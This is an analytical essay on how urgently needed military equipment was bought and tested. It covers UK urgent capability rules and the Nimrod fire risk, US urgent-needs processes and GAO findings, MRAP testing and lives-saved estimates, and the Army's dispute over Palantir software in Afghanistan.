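Britain long used the term "urgent operational requirement" for equipment that forces needed faster than normal purchasing allowed. American units in Iraq and Afghanistan had their own urgent requests. The Ministry of Defence's *Procuring urgent capability requirements* uses a newer term, "urgent capability requirement", for a similar route that covers unforeseen threats, critical risks to a mission, and new safety needs where lives are at risk. Urgently required munitions still go through safety review, but the Defence Safety Authority's *OME Safety Review Panel (OSRP) Process* (2019) sets out a separate process for them.

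Equipment introduced urgently becomes harder to question the longer it stays in service. Crews come to rely on it, and each year without an accident looks like another reason to leave it alone. The people who accepted the original risk move to other jobs, and their knowledge of what they had no time to test often goes with them. The British government accepted a risk in 1982 to fight a particular war, and the crew of XV230 were still exposed to it in a different war, on a much older aircraft.

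British aviation rules address this by setting a deadline. They allow two special clearances, one for operational emergencies and one for equipment with limited safety evidence. In 2015 the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 15 34* announced a five-year limit on both. Before the five years ended, the equipment had to enter the aircraft's ordinary release to service, or those responsible had to apply to the authority. In 2018 *NAA 18 35* clarified how the limit applied to clearances based on limited evidence. The authority later moved the rules on special clearances into its main regulation on release to service, and the 2025 draft kept both clearances.

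The Ministry of Defence's general safety policy covers more than aircraft. *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), issued in September, requires frameworks that build safety into the design, purchase, operation and modification of equipment. Its definition of equipment covers vehicles, platforms, systems and services acquired to meet a military need, which appears to include anything bought urgently.

A five-year limit would have forced a decision on the Nimrod's refueling system in 1987. That would have been better than leaving it to chance, but it might not have prevented the fire, because the danger remained after British Aerospace replaced the emergency fit with a permanent one in about 1989. To find the danger, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the refueling system to the hot-air pipe in the dry bay and ask what would happen if fuel reached the pipe.

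## Urgent equipment requests in Iraq and Afghanistan

US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan could often tell within days whether a new camera or bomb detector helped them, whereas Nimrod crews could hardly have seen the fire risk in their aircraft. But the Pentagon often did not find out whether the equipment helped, because it had put far more effort into sending it quickly than into learning how well it worked.

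GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) counts at least 31 organizations in the Pentagon that managed urgent needs, with at least $76.9 billion in funding from fiscal 2005 through 2010. The Army had taken urgent requests from its units since 1987, and the Marine Corps set up its own process in 2003. A joint process, which Congress ordered in 2002, covered needs that more than one service shared.

### From the unit to the first delivery

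According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010), an urgent-needs request went through seven steps, which were much the same in all three processes.

1. A unit or a theater official identified a need, and an officer ranked colonel or higher submitted the request. It could name a product or just describe a problem.
2. The theater command, such as Multi-National Corps-Iraq, reviewed the request and endorsed it.
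3. US Central Command, which oversaw both wars, or its Army or Marine component, validated the request or rejected it.
4. Headquarters approved a solution. Army and Marine requests went to their own services. Joint requests went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office created in 2004 to clear obstacles. The cell sent requests about homemade bombs to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) and assigned a military service to each of the others.
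5. The service or organization in charge found the money.
6. A program office awarded a contract or changed an existing one.
7. The program office managed production and delivered the first items to the theater.

None of these steps is a safety review. Any testing took place during the later steps, and the list ends at the first delivery, before anyone could know how the equipment performed in combat.

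The joint process initially had a target of 120 days. Officials at the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell found this too hard to meet and allowed up to two years without changing the written rules.

### The power to waive testing

In late 2004 Congress gave the secretary of defense rapid acquisition authority. To use it, the secretary had to determine, personally and in writing, that troops urgently needed the equipment to fix a deficiency that had already led to combat deaths. The secretary then named a senior official, who aimed to award a contract within 15 days and could waive laws, policies and regulations that would slow the purchase unnecessarily. The waivers could cover rules on setting requirements, on research, development, testing and evaluation, and on inviting bids, choosing suppliers and awarding contracts.

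A senior official could therefore send equipment to war without its normal testing. The main safeguards were that named people had to take responsibility and that the authority covered at most $100 million of equipment a year. The Pentagon used the authority only four times from 2005 through 2009, twice for bomb jammers and twice for the Sky Warrior drone. The services showed little interest because they thought using it could disrupt their existing programs.

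Tight schedules probably limited testing more than waivers did. In one case in GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012), testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks. Some testing also overlapped with production. GAO cites an inspector general's finding that JIEDDO decided to mass-produce a radar for detecting buried bombs before determining whether it was effective.

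Officials sometimes put caution ahead of urgency. Staff at Camp Bucca, a US detention center in Iraq, requested the Active Denial System, which uses electromagnetic radiation to cause a burning sensation on the skin, to stop violence among detainees. The detainees, rather than the staff, would have borne the risk. The Pentagon did not want to use the system in a detention center before troops had used and evaluated it elsewhere, and Central Command withdrew the request in April 2008.

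### Whose requests they were

During the wars, the Army received almost 300 urgent requests a month, up from 20 or fewer a year beforehand. Army officials estimated that about 97% of the requests were for equipment the Army already had, rather than new technology. An artillery unit sent to fight as infantry, for example, needed fewer howitzers and more armored vehicles.

Some requests for newer equipment clearly came from operators. Units were already buying satellite phones with their own money when an Army regulation made them file urgent requests for the phones instead. Others began with the group supplying the equipment. The Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which provides commanders with off-the-shelf technology, created a camera system for guarding bases, and a task force then requested it by name. Army officials told GAO that urgent requests often followed the group's proposals. The task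 force may well have needed the cameras, but the idea probably came from the Rapid Equipping Force.

Commands could also enlarge a request as they passed it up. One request was for extra armor for 130 vehicles. The theater command raised the number to over 15,000, and the next command raised it to almost 19,000, before Army headquarters approved about 10,000 kits. The original request shows demand from only one unit, though others may have needed the armor just as badly.

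Operators also had trouble getting requests through. Brigade-level officers wrote most of the requests but had little or no training in the process. Reviewing officers at higher levels might have had an hour and a half on the subject in a 14-week course. GAO found that some reviewers might reject requests based on personal preference, and that units sometimes had to submit the same need repeatedly.

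### How fast the equipment arrived

GAO found the Pentagon's databases too incomplete to show how quickly the process worked, so its staff visited forces in Iraq and traced 23 requests. Eleven were joint, six came from the Army and six from the Marine Corps. GAO chose them to cover a variety of needs, not at random, and included some that commanders considered a high priority and some that units had submitted through more than one process.

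Every request in GAO's sample except the two for the Active Denial System led to a first delivery within two years of theater endorsement. The sample cannot show how often urgent requests succeeded, because GAO first removed requests without a fielded solution from the pool and then added a few back.

The two years also exclude the time before a request was endorsed and, because GAO stopped counting at the first delivery, the time taken to deliver the rest of the order. In the 13 cases with records, endorsement came between 6 and 446 days after the request was written. The Marine Corps began fielding a night sight for rifles in July 2008, but by March 2009 only 528 of the 2,192 it had ordered had reached Iraq.

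GAO named funding as the primary cause of delay in 11 of the 23 cases. One request for communications equipment in Afghanistan took 474 days, and for 131 of those days the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell could not settle which service would pay. The Army took 293 days to find money for vans that X-rayed vehicles at checkpoints, although the vans were already on the market and theater commanders had made them a high priority. Because these delays came from funding, skipping tests would not have shortened them.

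Immature or complex designs caused almost as much trouble as funding. They also slowed seven of the 11 cases with funding problems and were the major problem in seven others. GAO contrasted these cases with the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon bought quickly during the same wars, partly by keeping to mature technologies.

The 2012 study had a stronger sample. GAO reviewed all 14 joint needs that the Joint Staff had validated from April 2008 through December 2010 with estimated costs above $100 million, plus 14 cheaper ones chosen at random. After dropping three, it found 45 separate projects, 30 of which had enough schedule data for GAO to track them from validation to fielding. Twenty-six of the 30 met the two-year limit or expected to, but 19 ran behind their own schedules, 12 of them by three months or more. Nine of the 30 had not delivered anything yet, so the results are partly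 forecasts.

Off-the-shelf products took a median of 13.5 months to reach troops, slightly longer than the 11 months for products that needed new technology. Choosing an off-the-shelf product, funding it and signing a contract took 9.5 of the 13.5 months. The new-technology projects were faster largely because they were already under way when the urgent request arrived.

Formal checks caused some delays. Approval of one system's ground station, network and aircraft came three months after the system was shipped to Afghanistan. JIEDDO's tests of two handheld detectors for nonmetallic and buried bombs also took time, but they showed that neither detector met requirements. The Army Research Laboratory corrected one of them, Minehound. Sending either detector out untested would have been faster, but soldiers would have relied on faulty equipment to judge where they could safely walk.

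### Angel Fire

Delivery speed is a poor measure of whether equipment worked, and none of the databases that GAO reviewed in 2010 recorded whether it did. GAO's main example of the consequences is Angel Fire, an aircraft-mounted camera system that watched a wide area. Ground troops wanted to spot snipers on rooftops and mortar teams beyond their line of sight, respond almost immediately, and review recent activity. They asked for coverage around the clock.

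The theater command endorsed the request in September 2006. By then the Marine Corps Combat Development Command had been pursuing a new aerial surveillance system for ten months, and the Marines had begun efforts to deploy Angel Fire itself in July. Although headquarters began this work before the formal endorsement, troops may have raised the need informally much earlier.

The Pentagon had barred JIEDDO from buying aircraft, so officials split the request into $19.5 million for developing the sensors and fitting them to aircraft, and about $15 million for the aircraft and related services. They secured the money in February 2007. JIEDDO had already concluded the previous December that it could not provide surveillance at night because the infrared sensors were too immature. The first aircraft entered service in September 2007 with only daytime cameras.

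Angel Fire stayed in the field for more than 18 months without meeting the request. The command withdrew the request in December 2008, and by March 2009 four aircraft had still not returned to the United States. Joint officials told GAO that the service responsible had not tracked how well the system worked and had sent no feedback after the first delivery.

JIEDDO had known for nine months before the cameras arrived that they could not see at night, so GAO is only partly right to present this as a failure of feedback. Feedback from Iraq could still have shown whether daytime coverage was worth having. The system might have caught enough snipers by day to justify its cost, or the snipers might have waited until dark. Nobody could tell without an assessment, and the joint process had no formal procedure for collecting one.

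### Why units did not report back

A unit that filed a request might get equipment it badly needed, but filing an assessment took time in the middle of a war and mostly benefited other units. In *Warfighter Support*, a July 2010 report on JIEDDO, GAO relays officials' view that collecting data was a low priority for soldiers in the field. The officials also admitted that, in the rush to deploy, their projects might lack adequate procedures for gathering data. JIEDDO did not require its projects to plan for feedback, so a unit willing to help might have had to work out for itself what to measure.

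Troop rotations made this harder. Officials on 15 of the 45 initiatives in the 2012 study reported problems as units moved in and out of the theater. The unit that received the equipment was not always the one that had requested it, and a newly arrived unit might not know what problem the equipment was meant to solve or how bad that problem had been before.

Senior officials disagreed about whose job the reporting was. In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff tried to add a feedback requirement to the joint process. The combatant commands, which run operations, replied that they were busy with the wars and that the law gave this duty to the services. The services thought the commands should report because they used the equipment. The draft failed, partly because of this dispute. The Army assessed equipment from its own process and from the joint projects it sponsored, but it concentrated on Army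 concerns. Under Army policy, managers also had to close a request if they had heard nothing 120 days after the scheduled delivery date, so they could close one without knowing whether the equipment had arrived.

JIEDDO also neglected some unwelcome data that it had. At a general's request, researchers compared the number of bomb incidents in parts of Iraq before and after one project began. The project was supposed to reduce attacks, but incidents had increased. JIEDDO officials told GAO that they did not analyze the data because the data would not demonstrate effectiveness. The increase did not prove that the project had failed, since JIEDDO may have sent it to places where attacks were already rising, but that uncertainty was a reason to study the figures more closely.

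JIEDDO also weakened its own checks on testing. One of its divisions reviewed how the organization tested projects and reported that the testers' monitoring of their own work was not functioning as intended. Managers considered these reviews redundant and ended them in May 2009. A later internal audit confirmed the division's finding.

### New rules, and little more feedback

An August 2012 directive formally established the Warfighter Senior Integration Group to set priorities among urgent needs and settle disputes. The group was under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it grew out of an earlier group that had overseen requests about homemade bombs since November 2009. The directive also required the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to establish procedures for commands to assess the equipment they received.

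Attention from senior officials seems to have sped up funding. In the 2012 study, the median wait from validation to funding fell from eight months for needs validated in 2008 to one month for those validated in 2010, and officials gave the earlier group some of the credit. Delivery times improved less steadily. The median time to first fielding was 22 months for 2008 requests, 12 for 2009 and 17 for 2010, though some figures were estimates. The Pentagon wanted a dedicated fund for joint urgent needs, but Congress put no money into it for fiscal 2015, according to GAO.

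From January 2012, new rules required the original sponsor of a request to assess the equipment within 90 days of its first fielding and classify it as a failure or limited success, a success for a limited time, or a success that met a lasting need. A 2013 instruction also required program managers to conduct a post-fielding assessment. GAO then marked its recommendation on feedback as implemented, based on the written requirements rather than a count of completed assessments.

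An audit four years later found that the requirements had not been enough. By then JIEDDO had become the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency (JIDA) and, according to Tilghman of Military Times, had shrunk from more than 3,000 employees in 2008 to about 1,000. The DoD Inspector General's *Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency Needs to Improve Assessment and Documentation* (2016) covers 95 counter-bomb projects worth $1.6 billion that the agency handed over or ended between October 2012 and July 2015. The agency handed over eight of them, which cost $112.5 million, to services, agencies or commands even though it had too little data to complete a required assessment.

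Eight out of 95 suggests that JIDA completed most of its own assessments. But when auditors asked for the sponsors' reports under the 2012 rule on four projects that answered joint urgent requests, the Joint Staff found none in its files. The sample was small and the auditors had chosen mostly expensive projects, so the result may not hold for every request. The Joint Staff's only means of enforcement appears to have been reminder e-mails, which the DoD Inspector General judged ineffective. In 2015 the Pentagon had extended the deadline from 90 days to six months.

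The Army had meanwhile closed its best source of field data. From January 2005 to December 2013, ATEC, the Army's test command, kept a team of testers with units in Kuwait, Iraq and Afghanistan to collect data, so feedback did not depend on soldiers finding time for it. The team could not cover everything, and Angel Fire went unassessed even though the team was already in the region. ATEC ended the team's work as troop numbers fell and did not tell JIDA. JIDA then gathered most of its data after units had left the theater, from sources such as interviews, surveys and after-action reports.

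JIDA spent $6.1 million on one of the audited projects, software for collecting and sending information about homemade bombs, then gave it to the Army in 2013 without proving that it worked. The Army spent another $10.9 million over two years before deciding that the software was not worth the cost. Army staff told the auditors that an operational assessment would have been difficult because no unit had an operational requirement for the software.

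The inspector general recommended controls to make sure sponsors completed their assessments within six months. The director of the Joint Staff agreed but did not say how he would make them meet that deadline.

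## Mine-resistant vehicles: testing while they were already in use

On 17 February 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, deputy commander of a Marine force in Iraq, made an urgent request for 1,169 Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs). These armored trucks have a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a bomb underneath, whereas a Humvee has a flat bottom close to the ground. After a long delay, the request led the Pentagon to buy more than 16,000 MRAPs. It sent MRAPs to war while testers in Maryland were still blowing up others of the same designs.

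### Two lost years

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), Marine buyers had seen a draft of Hejlik's request and identified nine possible suppliers by November 2004. A working group then drafted a paper that recommended buying a limited number of vehicles at once. But in June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in the theater with the factory-armored model. He later told the auditors that he had not meant to rule out MRAPs. The Marine Corps Combat Development Command stopped work on the request in August 2005. Nobody formally refused it, but an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

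Hejlik told the auditors that he had expected the vehicles within two to five years and that the armored Humvee met the threat of 2005. The written request, which gave the need top priority, is better evidence of what he wanted at the time. Accounts of the threat also differ. The inspector general dates the increase in bombs under vehicles to the summer of 2006, but *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) argues that insurgents were already using every major type of bomb attack by early 2005.

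Commanders in Iraq asked again, for 185 vehicles in May 2006 and 1,000 more in July. These repeated requests are strong evidence of frontline demand. In November 2006 the Marine Corps gave one firm a contract, which led to the first 144 vehicles, and opened a competition for the rest. In the GAO testimony *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, Sullivan (2009) counts about 33 months from Hejlik's request to the first operational capability. The first 21 months passed before anyone signed a contract.

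Lamb and colleagues blame those 21 months of delay, which safety testing did not cause, on the officials who decide what the services need. Many of these officials hoped for a future vehicle that would be both well protected and nimble, and some argued that insurgents would just build bigger bombs. Lamb and colleagues reply that by this logic no army would use armor. Bigger bombs also take longer to make and bury, so soldiers have a better chance of catching the people doing it.

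Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007. His order let the program claim scarce steel and other materials ahead of other military contracts. The approved number of vehicles rose to 15,838 by July 2008, including 12,000 for the Army. By July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204 MRAPs, and production funding had reached about $22.7 billion.

Operators clearly wanted the first thousand or so vehicles. The increase to 16,000 was due much more to Gates and to Congress, which played "a central role" according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011). Army units in Iraq had asked for better-armored vehicles since 2003, so the larger order may still have met a need in the field.

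### How the tests and orders overlapped

The MRAP program ran production, testing and fielding at the same time, while a normal program mostly finishes each step before starting the next. This was possible partly because the program needed little new technology. Mine-resistant trucks with V-shaped hulls had existed for years, and the Pentagon asked firms for designs they had already developed. Sullivan considered this the biggest difference between MRAPs and slower programs.

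In early 2007 the Marine Corps signed contracts with nine firms and ordered four test vehicles from each. One firm could not deliver in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. The Marine Corps then ordered 395 vehicles from five of the remaining firms before the first phase of tests had finished.

*Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) describes the tests at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. About 90% of the first phase tested whether the crew would survive, and about 10% tested driving. A platoon of soldiers and a platoon of marines also tried the vehicles. A design could pass with minor driving faults but needed a clean result on survival. The manufacturers had staff at the test center, so they could change a design and have it retested quickly.

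The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the main independent tester, reported the results in its fiscal 2007 assessment, *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*. Five makers went on to the next phase. The program dropped Oshkosh Truck, Textron and Protected Vehicles over shortfalls in blast protection, driving performance and usefulness for missions.

The second phase added more blasts, longer drives, and electronics such as radios. In the first phase, testers had used weights in place of the electronics because the services had not yet decided what to install. In the third phase, testers used more powerful weapons and drove each vehicle up to 12,000 miles. Troops also ran operational tests, using the vehicles in simulated missions at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona until June 2008. The program office considered each phase's results, along with cost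 and production capacity, when deciding on further orders.

The military still bought most of the vehicles before testing was complete. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) found that the program ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before testing ended. Manufacturers had delivered 9,121 by May 2008.

The early orders wasted some money. Blakeman and colleagues count 160 vehicles that nobody could use in Iraq or Afghanistan, bought for $23 million from two makers whose designs then failed. GAO counts 110. The $23 million was about 0.1% of the production funding, and similar early orders placed with three successful makers led to earlier deliveries.

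The program also spent more on testing than usual. The Aberdeen commander, Colonel John Rooney, secured $12 million for its blast ranges and tripled their capacity between December 2006 and March 2007. The number of test dummies eventually rose from eight to 45. A typical program has so few prototypes that testers must finish the road trials before they can start the blast tests. Aberdeen had 58 MRAPs, so it could do both at once.

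Brigadier General Michael Brogan, who led the Marine Corps' buying command, defended the process at an October 2009 House hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Department of Defense's Rapid Acquisition Process* (2010). He said that the program took every step normally required of a program its size, though not in the usual order, and called the number of trucks in troops' hands "the only metric that mattered". A manager who thinks this way will deliver quickly, but someone else needs to look for faults.

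### Faults that came with the vehicles

Most designs met the blast requirements in the first phase of testing. But GAO reported that road tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in vehicles from every maker, though it did not give the classified details. In response, the program changed designs, repaired finished vehicles and limited where troops drove them. A late design change could require refitting thousands of trucks.

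The protection caused some of the problems. As Lamb and colleagues point out, raising the hull and adding armor made the trucks less stable. It also made them too bulky for narrow streets and rough ground. McGivern writes in the column *Vehicles that protect the troops* that they tended to roll over and collapse bridges, but gives no figures. The crews of soldier-built gun trucks had faced the same conflict between armor and stability. In September 2008 the program bought 822 trucks in a smaller, lighter version of the MaxxPro model to improve mobility.

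By September 2009 the program had bought 1,283 independent suspension kits to help Marine and special operations vehicles drive off-road in Afghanistan. DOT&E's fiscal 2009 assessment, *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Family of Vehicles*, describes a June 2009 trial in which Marine drivers compared modified Cougar MRAPs with the originals. The modified vehicles rode considerably better on every type of road. Blast tests of the modified Cougar led to further changes to its suspension and interior. The Pentagon also ordered a separate all-terrain MRAP for Afghanistan.

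Other upgrades dealt with fire and with explosively formed penetrators, bombs that shoot a slug of metal through armor. Live-fire tests showed that a new fire-suppression system worked. Armor against penetrators was harder to add because its weight could hurt the trucks' performance in other ways.

Buying from several makers sped up production but made repairs harder. In 2010 mechanics at Bagram Air Field in Afghanistan lost a special nut while replacing the oil pan on a new MRAP. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) reports that the truck sat idle for weeks until a new nut arrived.

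### A success, with a warning

Sullivan told Congress in 2009 that the approach "was successful" and that its results were "very good overall". In a survey, more than 300 soldiers were satisfied with the vehicles overall. They considered MRAPs well suited to supply convoys and clearing routes, but not to patrols in cramped streets or long off-road drives. Sullivan credited the program's simple requirements, proven technology and competition between makers. He cautioned that few other programs could have top priority and nearly unlimited money.

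The Pentagon's test office was more worried about buying the vehicles before testing them fully. Its fiscal 2008 assessment, *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, confirmed that all six models protected their crews against the required threats. But the office rated two models, the RG-31 and the RG-33L, unsuitable for operations, mainly because they were unreliable. The RG-33L was also hard to tow. The office warned that buying so quickly after minimal testing "provides little opportunity to incorporate design modifications" before troops used the vehicles. A year earlier, it had urged the Pentagon to balance speed against the need to fix significant faults before deployment.

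These judgments are compatible. Sullivan was asking whether the program had delivered protection quickly, and the test office accepted that operational need had driven the haste. The office's warning would have mattered far more if the hull had been faulty, because mechanics can replace a suspension, but no kit could have fixed thousands of trucks whose basic shape failed to protect the crew. The program was right to test crew survival first, and it took its largest risk by ordering production before it had even those results.

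The test office also asked the Army's test command to assess every model using data from units at war. Test ranges could show how a truck withstood a known bomb, but not how insurgents and drivers would change their behavior once the trucks arrived.

### How many lives did they save?

In 2011 the Pentagon estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives. A year later an official admitted this was too high, and the Pentagon gave a figure of more than 2,000 for Afghanistan, according to the news report *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. The earlier figure was never very plausible, because it was more than nine times the number of US troops who had died in Iraq from all causes by the end of 2008.

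There is better evidence that MRAPs protected the people inside them. Diplomatic Courier reported that by about 2008, 6% of troops in MRAPs were killed or injured, compared with 22% in armored Humvees. The inspector general reported that marines were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP.

In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan (not the GAO official) asked whether units with MRAPs lost fewer soldiers overall. They used data on about a fifth of Army battalions in Iraq over 71 months and compared each battalion's monthly deaths with its numbers of light vehicles, medium vehicles (mostly armored Humvees) and heavy vehicles (MRAPs). Their fuller models adjusted for the month, the province and lasting differences between units.

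Replacing light vehicles with medium ones seemed to save lives in infantry units at an acceptable cost. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones made little difference. The economists valued a life at $7.5 million, a common figure in such studies, so every 100 of these replacements had to prevent about 0.16 deaths a month to be worth the money, but the average estimate for infantry was close to zero. Tank and cavalry units seemed to suffer more deaths, perhaps because they used their tanks less once they had MRAPs.

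Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had lobbied the Marine Corps to buy MRAPs, called the analysis "incomprehensible". He told Breaking Defense that the economists had used too little data and had not examined how each soldier died. He also argued that MRAPs forced insurgents to use up explosives faster and prepare attacks in ways that were easier to spot.

In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan accept that a soldier is safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off. But they argue that survival rates per attack overstate the benefit, because insurgents might attack soldiers on foot instead and soldiers in safer trucks might take more risks. They concede that the Army's totals left out some MRAPs, but think there were too few to change the result. If the changes in insurgent behavior that Gayl describes affected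 deaths in the units that had the trucks, their method would count that effect, but it could miss benefits that spread across a whole province.

A later article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, criticizes the study for ignoring wounded soldiers. This is only partly fair, because the economists did estimate the effects on injuries. But they left injuries out of the cost per life saved, which makes the vehicles look less cost-effective.

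The economists raised the most serious limitation themselves. MRAPs reached the Army in Iraq in large numbers only after the fighting had eased, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. When they roughly adjusted for heavier fighting, the cost per life saved for infantry fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well below their limit. They call this evidence "very suggestive". If it is right, the lost two years explain much of the poor result.

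Lamb and colleagues tried to estimate how many US troops died because of the delay. They calculated that if MRAPs had started arriving after the February 2005 request and had prevented 65% of deaths from bombs, total US deaths in Iraq by the end of 2008 would have been 2,612 instead of 4,221. That difference of about 1,600 is too large. According to the Center for Public Integrity, bombs and other explosive devices killed 2,145 troops in Iraq from the start of the war to November 2008, and 65% of that is about 1,400. Even 1,400 is too high, because some of those troops died before February 2005 and others would not have been in an MRAP. The delay probably still led to many deaths, but nobody has a reliable number.

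### When is it worth fielding before the tests?

A simple calculation can show what the decision depends on. Suppose a tool is ready to use now, but testing it first would take T months. The net number of lives saved by fielding it now is:

T·p·b − q·h·D

Here p is the chance that the tool works, and b is the number of lives it saves each month if it does. The tool has a hidden fault with probability q, and h is the number of lives lost to that fault each month. D is the number of months until someone finds and fixes the fault.

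Suppose T = 6, p = 0.9, b = 10, q = 0.2 and h = 5. These numbers are invented, not estimates for MRAPs. Fielding now saves an expected 6 × 0.9 × 10 = 54 lives during the six months that testing would have taken. If testing continues alongside use and leads to a fix within six months, the expected loss from the fault is 0.2 × 5 × 6 = 6 lives, for a net gain of 48. If the fix takes 120 months, the expected loss is 120 lives, for a net loss of 66. The two options break even if the fix takes 54 months.

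The benefit of early fielding stops growing after six months, because a tested version would have been available by then. But a fault can keep causing harm for as long as it remains, and the Nimrod flew with its faults for years.

The calculation assumes that testing first would always reveal the fault and allow a fix before fielding. If testing would catch only half of such faults, waiting prevents only half the harm, and the 120-month loss shrinks from 66 lives to 6. The calculation also assumes that b and h stay constant, that a tool that doesn't work does no other harm, and that the enemy does not adapt. It counts operators' and other people's lives equally, which can hide the fact that operators may be slow to notice a fault that kills only strangers, making D longer.

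The dispute over MRAPs is largely about b. If b is 1 instead of 10, the gain from fielding early falls to 5.4 lives, and even a fault fixed in six months makes the expected result slightly negative. Justifying a rush into use therefore requires both evidence that a tool works in a test and an estimate of how much good it will do in the months that testing would take.

Delaying without testing is worse still. With the same invented numbers, waiting 21 months, as the Marines did before the first contract, would lead to an expected 189 deaths, and no one would learn anything about the fault.

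## Palantir in Afghanistan: units that wanted different software

Army units in Afghanistan wanted software from Palantir, a Silicon Valley data-analysis company with early funding from the CIA's venture capital arm. Marines in Iraq had waited for trucks that their service had not yet bought, but Palantir's software competed with the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), on which the Army had already spent more than $2 billion. In 2012, after surveying soldiers who had used Palantir, Army testers recommended installing more of it. The Army then withdrew the testers' report and told people to destroy their copies.

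Much of the press coverage favored the soldiers, and the fullest account of the Army's internal e-mails comes from Palantir's own lawsuit. Test reports and court rulings support only parts of that account.

### What the two systems did

DCGS-A was the Army's main system for processing intelligence. DOT&E's test report *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes it as a network of servers, workstations and ground stations that combined 16 older applications. It took in data from drones, surveillance aircraft, intercepted communications and human sources, along with weather and terrain data.

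Palantir's software let analysts search many databases at once and see the results as a map or a chart of connections between people, places and attacks. General Harold Greene, an Army acquisition official, told The Washington Times (2012) that it did "a small subset" of what DCGS-A did, though he admired how easy it was to learn and use. But analysts hunting for bomb makers depended heavily on that subset.

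### What the units asked for

The Army's 5th Stryker Brigade trained on Palantir before it went to Afghanistan in 2009, according to TheBlaze's *The Software You've Likely Never Heard About That Could Have Saved Soldiers' Lives* (2014). In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior US intelligence officer in Afghanistan, filed an urgent-needs request. He wrote that poor analysis tools meant "operational opportunities missed and lives lost". Palantir's *Complaint* (2016), which opened its lawsuit, describes this as a request for Palantir. But in the passages it quotes, Flynn asks only for a type of tool, and a separate staff proposal named the company. The Army promised a cloud version of DCGS-A instead. A year later the Senate Armed Services Committee found this work well behind schedule.

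The best-known request came after roadside bombs killed four soldiers from one brigade near Kandahar in five days in November 2011. The New Republic's *Boondoggle Goes Boom* reports that an intelligence analyst then e-mailed several software companies to ask what they had for countering such bombs. Palantir replied, and its field representative, who was already in Afghanistan, came to the base. The analyst's team had spent a day and a half trying to make a map with DCGS-A. The analyst said the representative showed them ten times as much information in three hours, including four earlier failed attacks with the same type of device.

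Later that month the 82nd Airborne Division, which oversaw Army operations in southern Afghanistan, asked for Palantir at a cost of $2.5 million. In a memo obtained by The Washington Times, the division said that hard analytical problems took "several days" with existing tools and "a few hours" with Palantir. Headquarters sent more DCGS-A equipment and staff. An internal e-mail mentioned "our efforts to turn off" the funding for Palantir. The division kept asking, and one of its officers wrote that his team would not "struggle with an ineffective intel system" in the middle of a heavy fight. According to Palantir's complaint, approval came at the end of February 2012, after General Raymond Odierno, the Army chief of staff, intervened.

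In December 2012, Army generals said they had granted nine of 13 requests for Palantir. An aide to Representative Duncan Hunter replied that some commanders had waited months or had gone to other agencies for approval. Hunter, a former Marine officer, was Palantir's main advocate in Congress. By 2015, Palantir counted 28 requests. WORLD's *Army wrestles with competing intel analysis software tools*, which draws on Associated Press reporting, says officials approved only two of a later group of requests, both after members of Congress intervened.

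### Who wrote the requests?

In July 2012 an Army memo said that commercial vendors had "ghost written" many requests from the field. A member of Hunter's staff who had read them told The Washington Times that the requests were based on how well Palantir worked.

The texts give the Army's claim some support. The 82nd Airborne's sentences about days and hours appear word for word in a May 2012 request from the 3rd Infantry Division, including the phrase "In our experience", although that division was still preparing to deploy. A brigade of the 82nd reused part of the passage the same month. Officers may well have copied a request that had worked, so the shared wording doesn't show that Palantir wrote any of it. It does mean that the drop from days to hours is probably one unit's estimate rather than a result several units measured separately.

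Palantir's lobbyists also told legislators that the Army was wasting money and risking soldiers' lives. A lobbying registration in ProPublica's database lists "Army's use of DCGS and the Palantir System" among its subjects. Mitchell (2016), in *How Silicon Valley's Palantir wired Washington*, reports that Palantir won $1.2 billion in federal business in seven years and got members of Congress to add favorable language to defense bills.

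So the company helped create the demand by showing units what its product could do and by making it politically risky to refuse them. The demand was still real, since the analyst in Kandahar contacted Palantir first, and the 82nd Airborne spent three months pushing for different software even though it already had DCGS-A.

### The report that the Army withdrew

In February 2012 Odierno ordered ATEC, the Army's test command, to assess Palantir. The order, as quoted in Palantir's complaint, covered both systems, but the complaint also quotes an instruction to one evaluator that the survey "should not be a comparison".

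ATEC issued its report on 25 April. Of 100 people surveyed, 96 agreed that Palantir was effective in supporting their mission. The other four were undecided, according to TheBlaze's *Do Your Own Homework* (2014). ATEC recommended installing more Palantir servers in Afghanistan and setting up formal training. It also quoted a supervisor who called DCGS-A "overcomplicated".

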